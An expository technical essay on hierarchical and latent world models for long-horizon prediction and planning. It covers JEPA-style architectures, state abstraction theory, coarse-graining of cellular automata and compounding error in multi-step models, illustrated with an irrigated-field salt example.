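A model that predicts images has to account for every pixel, including leaves moving in the wind. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latent states instead. An encoder E turns each observation oₜ into a latent state zₜ, and a predictor F estimates the next latent state from zₜ and the action aₜ. The training loss is the distance between that estimate and the encoding of what the camera saw next:

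$$\left\|F(z_t,a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

A latent world model doesn't have to render details such as the leaves on a tree. If the encoder is trained together with the predictor, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out whatever the predictor can't predict.

An encoder could lower the loss even further by leaving out everything and giving the same output for every image. Prediction would then be perfect but the model would be useless, a failure called collapse. One way to prevent it is to use an encoder already trained on other images and keep it fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty called SIGReg, which projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions and measures how far their distribution along each one is from a standard bell curve. Constant outputs get a high penalty, so the latent states have to spread out, but the penalty does not determine which features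 of the world they describe.

LeCun proposed this approach in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, as a stack of joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Each upper JEPA would take as input the latent states of the one below and predict further ahead. The top level would plan a rough route to the goal, and the states along that route would become targets for the level below. The paper did not include a working system, although other researchers had already built some of the parts.

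### Earlier designs with jumps and subgoals

Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018) described TD-VAE, a DeepMind model that jumps directly between latent states far apart in time, in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*. They gave several reasons for jumping. People don't plan a trip abroad second by second. Some events are hard to predict but don't affect what comes later, so there is no need to simulate them. And a change over a long gap can be a stronger training signal than the small changes between neighbouring steps. Salt in the field, for example, rises by only 0.1 units in a day of heavy watering but by 10 units in 100 days.

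They also explain why the jumps have to be between states, not observations. A single picture of a sliding digit doesn't show whether it is moving left or right, so a model that predicts only the picture can't make another jump from it. TD-VAE therefore keeps a running code b that summarises everything observed so far, and samples a latent state z from a belief distribution p_B(z | b). Training uses two moments, t₁ and t₂, separated by a random gap. The model samples a state z₂ for the later moment, then uses a distribution q to work out with hindsight what the earlier state z₁ probably was. The loss, averaged over these samples, is

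$$-\log p(x_2\mid z_2)+\log\frac{p_B(z_2\mid b_2)}{p(z_2\mid z_1)}+\log\frac{q(z_1\mid z_2,b_1,b_2)}{p_B(z_1\mid b_1)}$$

The first term is low when the later state, z₂, explains the observation x₂. The second is low when the model could have predicted z₂ from z₁ in a single jump, and the third is low when it could have inferred z₁ using only information available at t₁. Minimising the third term pushes the code at t₁ to hold whatever will matter at t₂.

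In one test, TD-VAE received one number per step from a noisy oscillator. After a jump of 20 steps, it predicted the oscillator's frequency, magnitude and position well. After 100 steps, it still predicted the frequency and magnitude well, but it predicted the position less accurately because the noise had made it unpredictable. This is the pattern LeCun's argument requires. But the frequency and magnitude stay nearly constant, so the model only had to retain them, whereas to predict salt it would have to add up changes over time.

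In a second test, the oscillator's final frequency depended on which of two early frequencies had been higher, with a gap of 100 steps in between. Gregor and colleagues checked whether the network's running code still recorded which had been higher just before the final stretch. The network retained this information better when trained on jumps than when trained on next-step prediction, especially when the gap was long and its memory was small. They left planning with the model to future work.

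Danijar Hafner and co-workers published Director in 2022. Mittal and colleagues describe it as a two-level hierarchy in which a high-level planner selects subgoals in latent space and a low-level policy carries them out. The hierarchy applies only to choosing actions, and the world model still predicts one step at a time.

THICK, which Christian Gumbsch and co-workers published in 2024, gave the world model itself a second level. Part of the lower level's latent state, called the context, changes only at important moments, such as when the agent picks up a key. The upper level predicts only these changes, so its jumps vary in length. This design suits tasks with distinct events. It would probably work badly for salt, which rises a little every day with nothing to mark a change until the crop fails.

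### How a shared latent space connects two levels

Director and THICK learn from rewards for particular tasks. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which learns only from recorded observations and actions and receives its task afterwards, as a picture of the goal. Zhang, Terver and LeCun all worked on HWM before *H-JEPA*.

The version for a real robot arm was trained on about 130 hours of recordings. A fixed, pretrained encoder turns each camera image into a latent state. The lower-level model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next latent state from the current one and a small movement of the arm.

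To train the upper level, the researchers cut the recordings into segments lasting from a third of a second to 4 seconds. They chose three frames from each segment as waypoints, with the middle one at a random point. An action encoder compresses all the movements between one waypoint and the next into a macro-action of four numbers, which the upper-level model uses to predict the latent state at the next waypoint. The researchers trained the encoder and the upper-level model together, so the macro-action comes to hold the information about the movements that helps predict that state.

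When the robot is in use, HWM encodes the current image as z and the goal image as z_g. It then solves two search problems:

$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H}\left\|z_g-F^{(2)}(l_1,\dots,l_H;z)\right\|_1\qquad\min_{a_1,\dots,a_h}\left\|\tilde z-F^{(1)}(a_1,\dots,a_h;z)\right\|_1$$

The planner first looks for macro-actions l that bring the state predicted by the upper-level model F⁽²⁾ as close as possible to the goal. The state this model predicts after the first macro-action, z̃, becomes the subgoal. The planner then looks for basic actions a that bring the state predicted by the lower-level model F⁽¹⁾ to z̃. The two models share a latent space, so the planner can compare their predictions directly.

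Each search starts with random candidates, keeps the best few and draws new candidates near them. On the robot, the upper search used 3,000 candidates of two macro-actions each for 15 rounds, and the lower search used 800 candidates of two movements each for 5 rounds. The robot made one movement, took a new picture and planned again at both levels.

### Results for HWM

In the main test, the arm had to pick up a cup and put it where the goal picture showed it. HWM succeeded in 35 of 50 trials. A flat planner, which searched through the same lower-level model without the upper level, failed in all 50. With a box instead of a cup, HWM succeeded in 30 of 50 trials and the flat planner again failed in all 50. HWM also opened or closed a drawer in 25 of 35 trials, compared with 10 of 35 for the flat planner.

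These trials were not fully independent. The cup test had ten pairs of start and goal positions, with five trials of each, and repeated trials nearly always ended the same way. HWM succeeded at least four times out of five on seven pairs, once on another and never on the remaining two. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the cup, 55% to 82%, assumes that all 50 trials were independent. Counting each pair once, as seven successes in ten, would widen the interval to about 35% to 93%, though seven in ten is still clearly better than none in ten.

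The flat planner failed because it looked only for the closest match to the goal picture, not because of compounding error. To move a cup, the arm first has to go and grasp it, which can make the scene look less like the goal, so the planner won't make that detour. Given an extra picture showing the grasp, the flat planner succeeded in 80% of trials with both objects, as did HWM with the same picture. The lower-level model could therefore predict well enough to do the task, and the upper level helped mainly by finding a useful subgoal.

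Push-T is a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers took start and goal positions from recordings, up to 75 steps apart. At 25 steps, HWM succeeded in 89% of trials and the flat planner in 84%. At 75 steps, the rates were 61% and 17%, respectively. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gives no trial count for Push-T, so the uncertainty in these percentages is hard to judge.

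A larger flat model, with 98 million parameters to HWM's 94 million, did not close the gap, scoring 15% at 75 steps. HWM could also match or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the computation per planning step. In the main comparison, HWM reached the goal in the longest mazes 83% of the time, against 44% for the flat planner. But the paper's comparison of model sizes gives 63% for a flat model of the standard size on mazes of the same length, so HWM's advantage there may be closer to 20 percentage points than 39.

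Success in the longest mazes fell from 83% to 37% when the upper level received the basic actions joined end to end instead of a learned code that compressed them. The size of the code also mattered on the robot. The upper planner often failed to find a valid plan when the code had fewer than four numbers, and it proposed subgoals that the lower planner couldn't reach directly when the code had many more.

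The researchers also compared the two models on recorded robot data, and the upper one was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. Success fell with distance for every method they tested. Many of HWM's failures on the robot were near misses or errors in judging depth. The researchers suggest that coarse subgoals can lose the detail needed for precise movements, and that longer tasks may need a more abstract latent space at each level. HWM's upper level predicts further ahead but isn't designed to drop detail, so its success supports planning at two timescales but provides little evidence about abstraction.

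### A separate latent space for each level

Zhang and colleagues took up that suggestion in *H-JEPA*. The first level encodes camera images, and each higher level uses its own encoder on the latent states of the level below. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. All the levels train together, each with its own prediction loss and SIGReg penalty, and the upper levels' losses also adjust the encoders below.

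Subgoals now need translating. Suppose that level 2 has predicted a subgoal ẑ⁽²⁾, and that level 1 predicts that some sequence of actions will lead to ẑ⁽¹⁾. The level-1 planner puts its own prediction through the level-2 encoder before comparing the two, and looks for the actions that minimise

$$\left\|E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)})-\hat z^{(2)}\right\|^2$$

Level 1 therefore has to match only the features that level 2 keeps. If level 2 describes where the robot is but not how its legs are placed, the planner can use any leg movements that get the robot to the target position.

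To find out what information each level kept, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover various quantities from the latent states. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot's position remained easy to recover at all four levels, but the state of its body became harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, an irrelevant dot moved smoothly between random teleports, which occurred every 35 steps on average. The dot's position also became harder to recover at higher levels, where predictions were more likely to span a teleport.

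This sorting happened only in some environments. Zhang and colleagues compared how fast different parts of each environment change. The second level dropped fast detail where the fastest part changed 3 to 13 times as fast as the slowest. It dropped little in a cube-lifting task, Push-T and real robot recordings, where the ratio was below 2. On the field, weather and salt change at very different rates, so the ratio would be large. But Zhang and colleagues caution that fast changes are not always unpredictable, since a fast, regular movement can be easy to predict.

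The table shows how often the planner succeeded with different numbers of levels. Each figure is an average over three training runs, all tested on the same 50 tasks.

| Task | Flat planner | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with a moving dot | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Picking up a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
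| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

A third level helped on three tasks, and a fourth worsened the average result on all of them. Performance on Push-T collapsed at three levels, probably for lack of data. Each training example must contain four states at the top level, which requires at least 61 consecutive steps with three levels and 121 with four. Push-T recordings average only 125 steps, so the three-level model had 58% as many training examples per pass through the data as the flat one, and the four-level model had 14%.

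### What separate latent spaces add

To separate the effects of abstraction and longer steps, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same code, data and settings as H-JEPA, but with one latent space for all levels. This version beat the flat planner on average in all four environments, so planning at several timescales helps by itself. In the robot maze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the version with one latent space. H-JEPA's advantage was smaller in the cube-lifting task, and the two designs performed about equally in the other two environments.

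They also tried abstraction without longer steps. The planner predicted with level 1 only but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. In the robot maze, the best of these measures gave success rates of 22% to 31%, depending on the model, compared with 18% for a separately trained flat planner. Distances in the level-1 space give the planner little guidance because most places in the maze look about equally far from the goal, while distances in the higher spaces fall steadily along the corridors. But the three-level model that reached 73% with full hierarchical planning reached only 22% this way, so most of its success depended on planning in stages.

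The best training data also differed between levels. In another test in the robot maze, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of the model separately. The planner succeeded 67% of the time when the lower level was trained on random exploration and the upper level on goal-directed movement, but only 2% of the time when the two datasets were swapped. A lower level needs data showing the effects of many different actions, while an upper level seems to need recordings in which the actions lead toward a goal.

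### When the most predictable feature is the wrong one

A model trained to keep what it can predict can keep the wrong information. This happened when Zhang and colleagues moved from simulations to DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. The room, lighting and objects differ between recordings but hardly change within one, so the easiest way to predict the next latent state is to encode which room the robot is in and ignore the robot. The model did this, and its plans were no better than keeping the arm still.

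Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem with an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the model to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. The model can't infer the action from latent states that describe only the room, so the encoder has to include the arm. With this loss, the flat model planned well. H-JEPA with two levels planned even better while using less computation, and it also clearly outperformed the version with a shared latent space.

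The DROID test used 16 recordings of about 7 seconds each, and no robot carried out the plans. Zhang and colleagues scored each plan by how closely its path followed the human operator's. In a simulated grasping task, they found that every successful attempt scored above a certain level, but most attempts above that level failed. They treat a higher score on DROID as evidence that one planner is better than another, and name tests on a physical robot as the next step.

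The inverse-dynamics loss might not cause the latent state to record salt. Heavy watering wets the topsoil immediately, so a latent state that recorded only moisture would be enough to identify the action.

### Two timescales for driving

Mittal and colleagues chose the abstract features in advance for Orbis 2, a driving model trained on 5,890 hours of video. Its upper level predicts a compressed version of the features produced by DINOv2, a pretrained image model that captures objects and layout better than fine texture. The upper level makes two predictions a second, each from roughly the previous 2.5 seconds. The lower level uses each prediction as a target and generates the five detailed frames leading up to it, at ten frames a second. Only the upper level receives steering commands.

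Mittal and colleagues compared several designs of similar size on 16-second videos of cars turning. They scored realism with FVD, where lower is better, and measured how much the score worsened from each 4-second stretch to the next.

| Design | FVD over 16 seconds | Average rise in FVD per stretch |
|---|---|---|
| One level, detailed | 170 | 102 |
| One level, abstract | 490 | 48 |
| Abstract at 2 frames a second, then detailed | 209 | 48 |
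| Detailed at 2 frames a second, then detailed | 208 | 81 |
| Abstract at 10 frames a second, then detailed | 551 | 137 |

The design with a single abstract level was stable but blurry, and the one with a single detailed level looked good at first but drifted. Mittal and colleagues adopted the third design, which was as stable as the abstract one and nearly as realistic as the detailed one. Longer steps gave less stability when the upper level predicted detailed features.

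In the last design, the abstract level made ten predictions a second, and the cars in the video tended to stop. Mittal and colleagues think the abstract features were too coarse to capture how far a car moves in a tenth of a second. An abstract model of the field that took daily steps could miss the salt in the same way, by rounding each day's 0.1 units down to zero.

Much of the stability came from the training method, so the hierarchy alone doesn't guarantee stable predictions. Mittal and colleagues first trained the upper level with diffusion forcing, then switched to predicting the next frame from clean recordings. When they used only next-frame training, the same two-level design got worse by 107 points per stretch, no better than the single detailed level.

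The full-size Orbis 2's score rose by 46 points per stretch, about half as much as that of Epona, the most stable rival. Over the first six seconds, however, Epona's videos of turning cars were more realistic, with an FVD of 124 against 188 for Orbis 2. Orbis 2 also followed altered steering commands more closely than Epona and the first Orbis model did. When the speed was halved, Orbis 2's path was off by 0.22 metres on average, compared with 1.76 metres for Epona. The scoring rescales each path to fit the intended one, so it measures the shape of the path much more than the speed.

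Mittal and colleagues did not use Orbis 2 to plan, and they note that training its two latent spaces separately limits how well the levels can work together. H-JEPA avoids this by training its levels jointly, but its encoder has to learn which features to keep. On DROID, the encoder needed the inverse-dynamics loss to retain information about the robot.

### From seconds to seasons

All these tests cover short periods. HWM's robot model trained on segments of up to 4 seconds, the DROID plans lasted about 7 seconds, and the main comparisons of Orbis 2's stability covered 16 seconds. The robot-maze tasks took an average of 82 simulator steps in the recordings, or about four steps at H-JEPA's third level.

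Predicting a season ahead would take either more levels or longer steps. If level 1 of H-JEPA predicted one day ahead and each level doubled the span, level 6 would predict 32 days ahead. With four states at the top level, each training example would cover 97 consecutive days, and a 300-day record contains only three non-overlapping periods of that length. If there were only two levels and the upper one predicted a month ahead, each example would still cover 91 days, so using fewer levels would barely reduce the need for long records.

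The slow features in these tests were also easy to see. The maze had a coloured floor so that the robot's location could be read from a single image, and the layout of a road is visible in every frame. Salt may not show in a picture of the field, and H-JEPA builds each latent state from a single observation. If the salt didn't show, the encoder could not recover its level, however slowly and predictably it rose.

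## The case that coarse prediction depends on the structure of the world

An encoder that could detect the salt would help an agent predict it a season ahead only if the salt followed some simple law. If each day's change depended on where every raindrop fell, no model that left out the raindrops could make the forecast, whether it used options, successor measures or several timescales. On this view, coarse prediction works only where the world has coarse regularities, and a better architecture can help a model find them but can't create them. The results for H-JEPA fit this view, since its second level dropped fast detail only in environments where some parts changed at least three times as fast as others.

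### When merging states is exact

State abstraction treats different detailed states as one coarse state, or group. An abstract MDP has these groups as its states and keeps the original actions and discount factor. Its rewards and probabilities are averages over the detailed states in each group. Abel defines the probability that action a leads from group x to group y as

$$T_\phi(y\mid x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}w(s)\sum_{s'\in y}T(s'\mid s,a)$$

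The inner sum is the chance that the detailed state s leads to any state in y. The weights w(s) add up to 1 within each group and determine how much each detailed state counts.

Any grouping produces an abstract MDP, but most groupings would predict badly. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged five types of abstraction from strictest to loosest. In Abel's restatement, the strictest allows two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group only if, for every action a and every group y,

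$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{s'\in y}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in y}T(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

Merged states must therefore have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group, though they may lead to different states within a group. When this condition holds, the weights don't matter, because these values are the same for every state in a group.

For example, suppose a field's soil is either fertile or salty and its topsoil is either damp or dry. The table gives the probabilities for one month of heavy watering.

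| From | To fertile, damp | To fertile, dry | To salty, damp | To salty, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile, damp | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fertile, dry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Salty, damp | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Salty, dry | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A month on fertile soil earns a reward of 1 and a month on salty soil earns nothing, however damp the topsoil is. The two fertile rows differ, but in each the chances of ending up salty add up to 0.3. Salty soil always stays salty. The agent can therefore ignore the topsoil and use a model with two states, in which fertile soil has a 30% chance of turning salty each month. The chance that the soil is still fertile after ten months is exactly 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, whether the topsoil started damp or dry.

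Now suppose that the chance of going from fertile and dry to salty and dry is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and that the chance of staying fertile and dry falls to 0.2 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Dry fertile soil now has a 50% chance of turning salty, while damp fertile soil still has a 30% chance. If damp and dry soil are weighted equally, the two-state model uses the average, 40%, and predicts a 36% chance that the soil is still fertile after two months. The true chance is 45% if the topsoil starts damp and 31% if it starts dry. A larger network or more data would not help, because the two fields need different predictions and the model's input doesn't show whether the soil is damp or dry.

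The looser types of abstraction merge states by the value of their actions or by which action is best. Li and colleagues proved that four of the five types preserve an optimal policy. The exception merges states whenever they share a best action, even if the value of that action differs. Only the strictest type also guarantees that the agent can predict the next group of states from the current one.

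### When states are only nearly alike

In many environments no two states match exactly, so Abel also studies groups of similar states. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. One of his rules merges two states only if their Q\* values differ by at most ε for every action. Suppose that there are finitely many states, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent finds the best policy for the abstract MDP. If it then follows that policy in the real one, the value it loses from any starting state is at most

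$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps. First, averaging over a group changes an action's value by at most ε, and further averaging at later steps adds at most γε, γ²ε and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, the agent may overrate a poor action by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so one bad choice can lose as much as 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent may make a similar mistake at every later step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

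The table shows the bound for ε = 0.001.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At γ = 0.999, the bound is larger than any possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, the values of merged states must therefore agree to within 0.005, even though they can be as high as 100. For an agent that gives distant rewards heavy weight, the bound provides a guarantee only if the merged states are almost identical in value.

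This is a worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. In Abel's experiments, increasing ε reduced the number of states and increased the loss of value, at rates that varied by task.

Coarse prediction requires structure in the world, but structure isn't enough, because the agent may have trouble finding a good grouping even when one exists. Calculating Q\* exactly means solving the original problem, which defeats much of the purpose of simplifying it. Abel reports that Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the most compact grouping is NP-hard.

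### Coarse states combined with options

Long courses of action, called options, are often useful to an agent that reasons about coarse states. But options can break the Markov property, because the agent's next action depends on the option it is running as well as on the state. Abel points out that a state then has no single value.

Coarse states also hide information. Suppose the agent records the salt only in bands of 3 units. Under heavy watering, the salt spends 30 days in each band, but the agent can't tell the first day from the last. A daily model of the bands can do no better than give the salt a 1 in 30 chance of moving up each day. The real crop is certain to die on day 300. The model predicts the same day on average, but with a standard deviation of about 93 days.

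Abel restores some guarantees by tying each option to one coarse state. The option can start anywhere in that state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. A plan assigns one option to each coarse state, so exactly one option determines the next action in every detailed state. The plan is therefore an ordinary policy in the original MDP, with a well-defined value.

He then proves that the best available plan loses at most ε/(1 − γ) if every coarse state has an option that is nearly optimal wherever in that state the agent starts. Nearly optimal here means that following the option until the agent leaves the state, and acting optimally afterwards, loses at most ε compared with acting optimally throughout. Conversely, he proves that if a coarse state has no good option, no plan can be close to optimal everywhere.

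On the field, one such option is "water heavily until the salt reaches the next band". It takes exactly 30 days from the bottom of a band, so chaining ten of these options predicts the correct date of the crop's failure. "Water lightly" fits less well because the salt never leaves its band, so the option never ends and an agent that chose it would never get to choose again.

Abel tested the approach on the four-room grid, treating each room as a coarse state. With one good option per room, four standard learning algorithms quickly found near-optimal policies, which was inevitable because they had no choices to make. With more good options per room, they needed more data. With random options, the algorithms still failed to learn after a million steps.

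These guarantees apply to the reward that the best plan can earn, not to the accuracy of the coarse forecast. Where the agent enters a room can still affect which door it leaves by, and a model that records only which room the agent is in can't account for this.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, make the process Markov again in a different way, by remembering the running option and letting the next option depend only on that and the current state. They report a proof that learning in a simplified version of this process preserves optimality. But the simplification has to be a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the rewards and transition probabilities of the original problem, so the proof also relies on the world having a structure that allows such a mapping.

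### Fast parts that settle

The changed version of the four-state field fails the exact test, but it soon follows a coarse law. The fields that are still fertile settle into a mix of about 69% damp and 31% dry, regardless of the starting mix. From the third month on, about 36% of the remaining fertile fields turn salty each month. A two-state model that used this rate would be inaccurate at first but almost exact later.

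Like an option model, this law holds for only one policy. If the farmer changed the watering to keep the topsoil damp, the monthly rate would fall to 30%.

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando proved a general result of this kind in 1961 for nearly decomposable systems, in which variables interact strongly within each part and only weakly between parts. At first, each part settles almost as if the others didn't exist. After that, the proportions within each part stay nearly constant, and the totals for the parts follow a simple law that involves only those totals.

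Suppose an earth bank separates two plots, and each plot has a near strip beside the bank and a far strip. Every day, 10% of the salt in each strip moves to the other strip of the same plot, while only 0.2% of the salt in each near strip seeps through the bank. At the start, the far strip of the first plot holds 100 units of salt and the other strips hold none.

The plot totals fail the exact merging test, because the amount of salt that crosses the bank depends on how much is in the near strip, not in the whole plot. On the first day nothing crosses. But the difference in salt between a plot's strips shrinks by about a fifth each day, and after 20 days the strips hold almost equal amounts. From then on, the near strip holds about half of its plot's salt, so about 0.1% of each plot's total crosses the bank every day.

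A coarse model could use that 0.1% rule from the start and ignore the strips. For day 20, it would predict 2.0 units in the second plot, when the true amount is 1.5. For day 300, it would predict 22.6, when the true amount is 22.1. The error comes almost entirely from the first few weeks, and it doesn't build up because the plots gradually even out.

The coarse model works because salt moves much faster within a plot than between plots. Climate emulators benefit from a similar difference in speed, since the weather changes over days and the ocean warms over years. If salt moved within a plot as slowly as it crossed the bank, the totals would not follow a simple law until most of the salt had spread out.

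### Coarse laws in cellular automata

Some systems seem to allow no shortcut. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Stephen Wolfram argued that many automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps. He also suggested that such systems are common in nature.

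Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, object that people rarely need every detail. They looked for coarse automata that would predict part of what the 256 originals do. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, and used a translation P to turn each block into one coarse cell. One step of the coarse automaton, g, had to match N steps of the original, f, for every starting row a:

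$$P\left(f^N(a)\right)=g\left(P(a)\right)$$

Running the original and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and then running the coarse version. This is the merging condition again, for a world without chance. If two rows are the same after blurring, their futures must also be the same after blurring.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of complexity. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspect they failed on these only because they lacked computing power. The number of translations into two colours to check rises from 65,534 for blocks of four cells to more than four billion for blocks of five.

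One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Black regions therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step, so a region's width is enough to calculate when it will vanish, without running the automaton.

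The coarse version of rule 146 keeps only the black regions at least three cells wide. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of the starting row and ran rule 146 again. The difference between the two runs spread without limit, but it was all in detail that the coarse version drops, so both runs had the same coarse history.

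However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, which makes it the strongest test among the 256 rules, but its coarse laws are much less useful. One of them merges just two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, and the result is as complex as the original. Another predicts only whether a block has the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so after the start the answer is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this result trivial. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable, which is more than this result supports.

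Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better case in a 14-colour automaton, designed by Albert and Culik, that can imitate any other automaton. Its coarse version has four colours and never changes. It correctly predicts that three kinds of structure will persist, and leaves out everything more complicated. However, the design left part of the rule table open, so Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose how to fill the gaps, and they made the cell keep its current colour in those cases.

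They also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Predicting the letters may require full simulation, but the digits don't depend on the letters and are easy to predict. Similarly, the salt in the original field is predictable because it doesn't depend on the weather.

Further experiments suggested that almost every automaton has some coarse law if the blocks are large enough. This weakens the claim that coarse regularities are rare, but many of these laws are as uninformative as the one about the missing pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid and the observer can choose only among those. An agent that needs to predict salt gains nothing if the world's only coarse law is about something else.

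### A small detail that decides a large outcome

Rule 128 also shows how coarse prediction can fail. A ring of 999 black cells stays black forever. If one cell starts white instead, the white region grows by one cell on each side at every step, and the whole ring is white after 499 steps. The two rings have opposite outcomes, although their starting shares of black cells differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

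Whether a coarse model predicts that white will take over depends on which details it keeps. Suppose the model uses blocks of three cells and gives each block the colour of the majority. The block with the white cell still counts as black, so the model represents both rings identically. But if a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the block with the white cell counts as white, and the model correctly predicts that white will take over. Both models are equally coarse, but the second works because it keeps the rare detail that determines the outcome, which an average or a majority vote would hide.

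The bank between the two plots could fail in a similar way. A small crack barely changes how much salt crosses today, so two fields with identical salt totals may have very different futures. If the bank gives way, salt will cross it quickly, and the 0.1% rule will no longer hold. If banks of this kind break about once in 3,000 days, a coarse model may still be able to forecast a roughly 10% chance that this one will break within 300 days. The model would have to track the crack to tell whether this particular bank is in danger.

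## Whether fewer prediction steps mean less error

Even where the world follows a coarse law, a coarse model can be too inaccurate to help an agent. In the irrigated field, a daily model with a steady error of 0.02 units per step can be wrong about the salt by 300 × 0.02 = 6 units on day 300. A model that makes ten 30-day jumps can be wrong by ten times its error per jump, so it helps only if that error is less than 0.6 units. This limit is a fifth of the 3 units that heavy watering adds in a month, just as the daily model's error is a fifth of what heavy watering adds in a day.

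The break-even point is lower if the daily errors are independent and average zero. Over a month they typically add up to 0.02 × √30, or about 0.11 units, so a monthly model with independent errors needs an error below 0.11 instead of 0.6. The break-even point also depends on L, the sensitivity in the bound on compounding error. Thirty daily errors can add up to at most 0.19 for soil moisture, where L = 0.9, but can reach 3.3 for weather detail, where L = 1.1. A single monthly prediction therefore has the most room to reduce error where daily steps amplify it.

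### Predicting every step from the same real state

In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), including three of the researchers who proved the compounding-error bound, propose a way around it. They train a separate function for each number of steps. The first predicts the state after one action, the second the state after two, and so on. Each function takes in the real state at the start of the rollout and the full sequence of actions up to the step it predicts. To predict the field's state on day 30, the function would take in the state of today's soil and thirty watering decisions.

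An agent following a policy still needs the predicted state for day 29 to choose its next action. But it never feeds that state back into the model, so the model doesn't have to predict what follows an impossible field.

Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the total reward over H steps, assuming the world is deterministic. When H = 8, the agent knows the first state and has to predict the other seven. With a one-step model, an error in the first prediction can affect all seven states, an error in the second can affect six, and so on, which makes 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 effects. With the multi-step model, each error affects only the state being predicted, so there are seven effects.

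A function with seven actions in its input is harder to learn than a function with one, and the full bounds allow for this:

$$\text{one-step: }\ \frac{H(H-1)}{2}C_1+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}C_2\qquad\text{multi-step: }\ (H-1)\,C_1+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}C_2$$

C₂ is the part of the error that comes from the action input, and C₁ is the rest. At H = 8, the coefficient of C₁ falls from 28 to 7, while the coefficient of C₂ stays at 28. Asadi and colleagues expect C₁ to be larger than C₂ in most cases.

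However, C₁ includes the training error, and the proof relies on the strong assumption that this error is the same for every number of steps. A network may fit a month of watering much less closely than a day. If the training error grew in proportion to the number of steps, that part of the advantage would disappear. The field example has the same break-even point, since 0.6 is thirty times 0.02.

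The experiments used three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Across 100 runs of each, an agent that estimated values from rollouts did at least as well with the multi-step model as with the one-step model. The multi-step predictions were also more accurate at longer range, and the multi-step model helped when the agent used it to choose actions. Training the multi-step model takes H times as much computation as training the one-step model, although the total running time never doubled.

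The longest predictions in these experiments were eight steps ahead. An agent using this design to predict day 300 would need hundreds of functions, and a 300-day record contains only one example of a 300-day sequence.

### When the one-step model has all the information it needs

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when direct prediction is worth the extra data. They studied linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus the effect of any action and some random noise. They compared three ways of predicting the next H steps:

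- a one-step model, rolled out;
- a direct model, which fits each of the H steps separately;
- a one-step model trained with a multi-step loss.

If the observations show the full state, all three models approach the best possible forecast as the number of observations N grows, and their excess error falls in proportion to 1/N. But Somalwar and colleagues prove that in the limit of large N, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest excess error and the direct model the highest. Because the same law holds every day, each day of data improves the one-step model's forecasts for all H days. The direct model has to learn each horizon separately, from outcomes that already contain several days of noise.

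A small case shows the size of the difference. Suppose that a quantity keeps a fraction a of its value each day and then receives random noise with a variance of 1. For a forecast two days ahead, their formulas give excess errors of

$$\text{one-step, rolled out: }\ \frac{4a^2}{N}\qquad\text{direct: }\ \frac{1+3a^2}{N}$$

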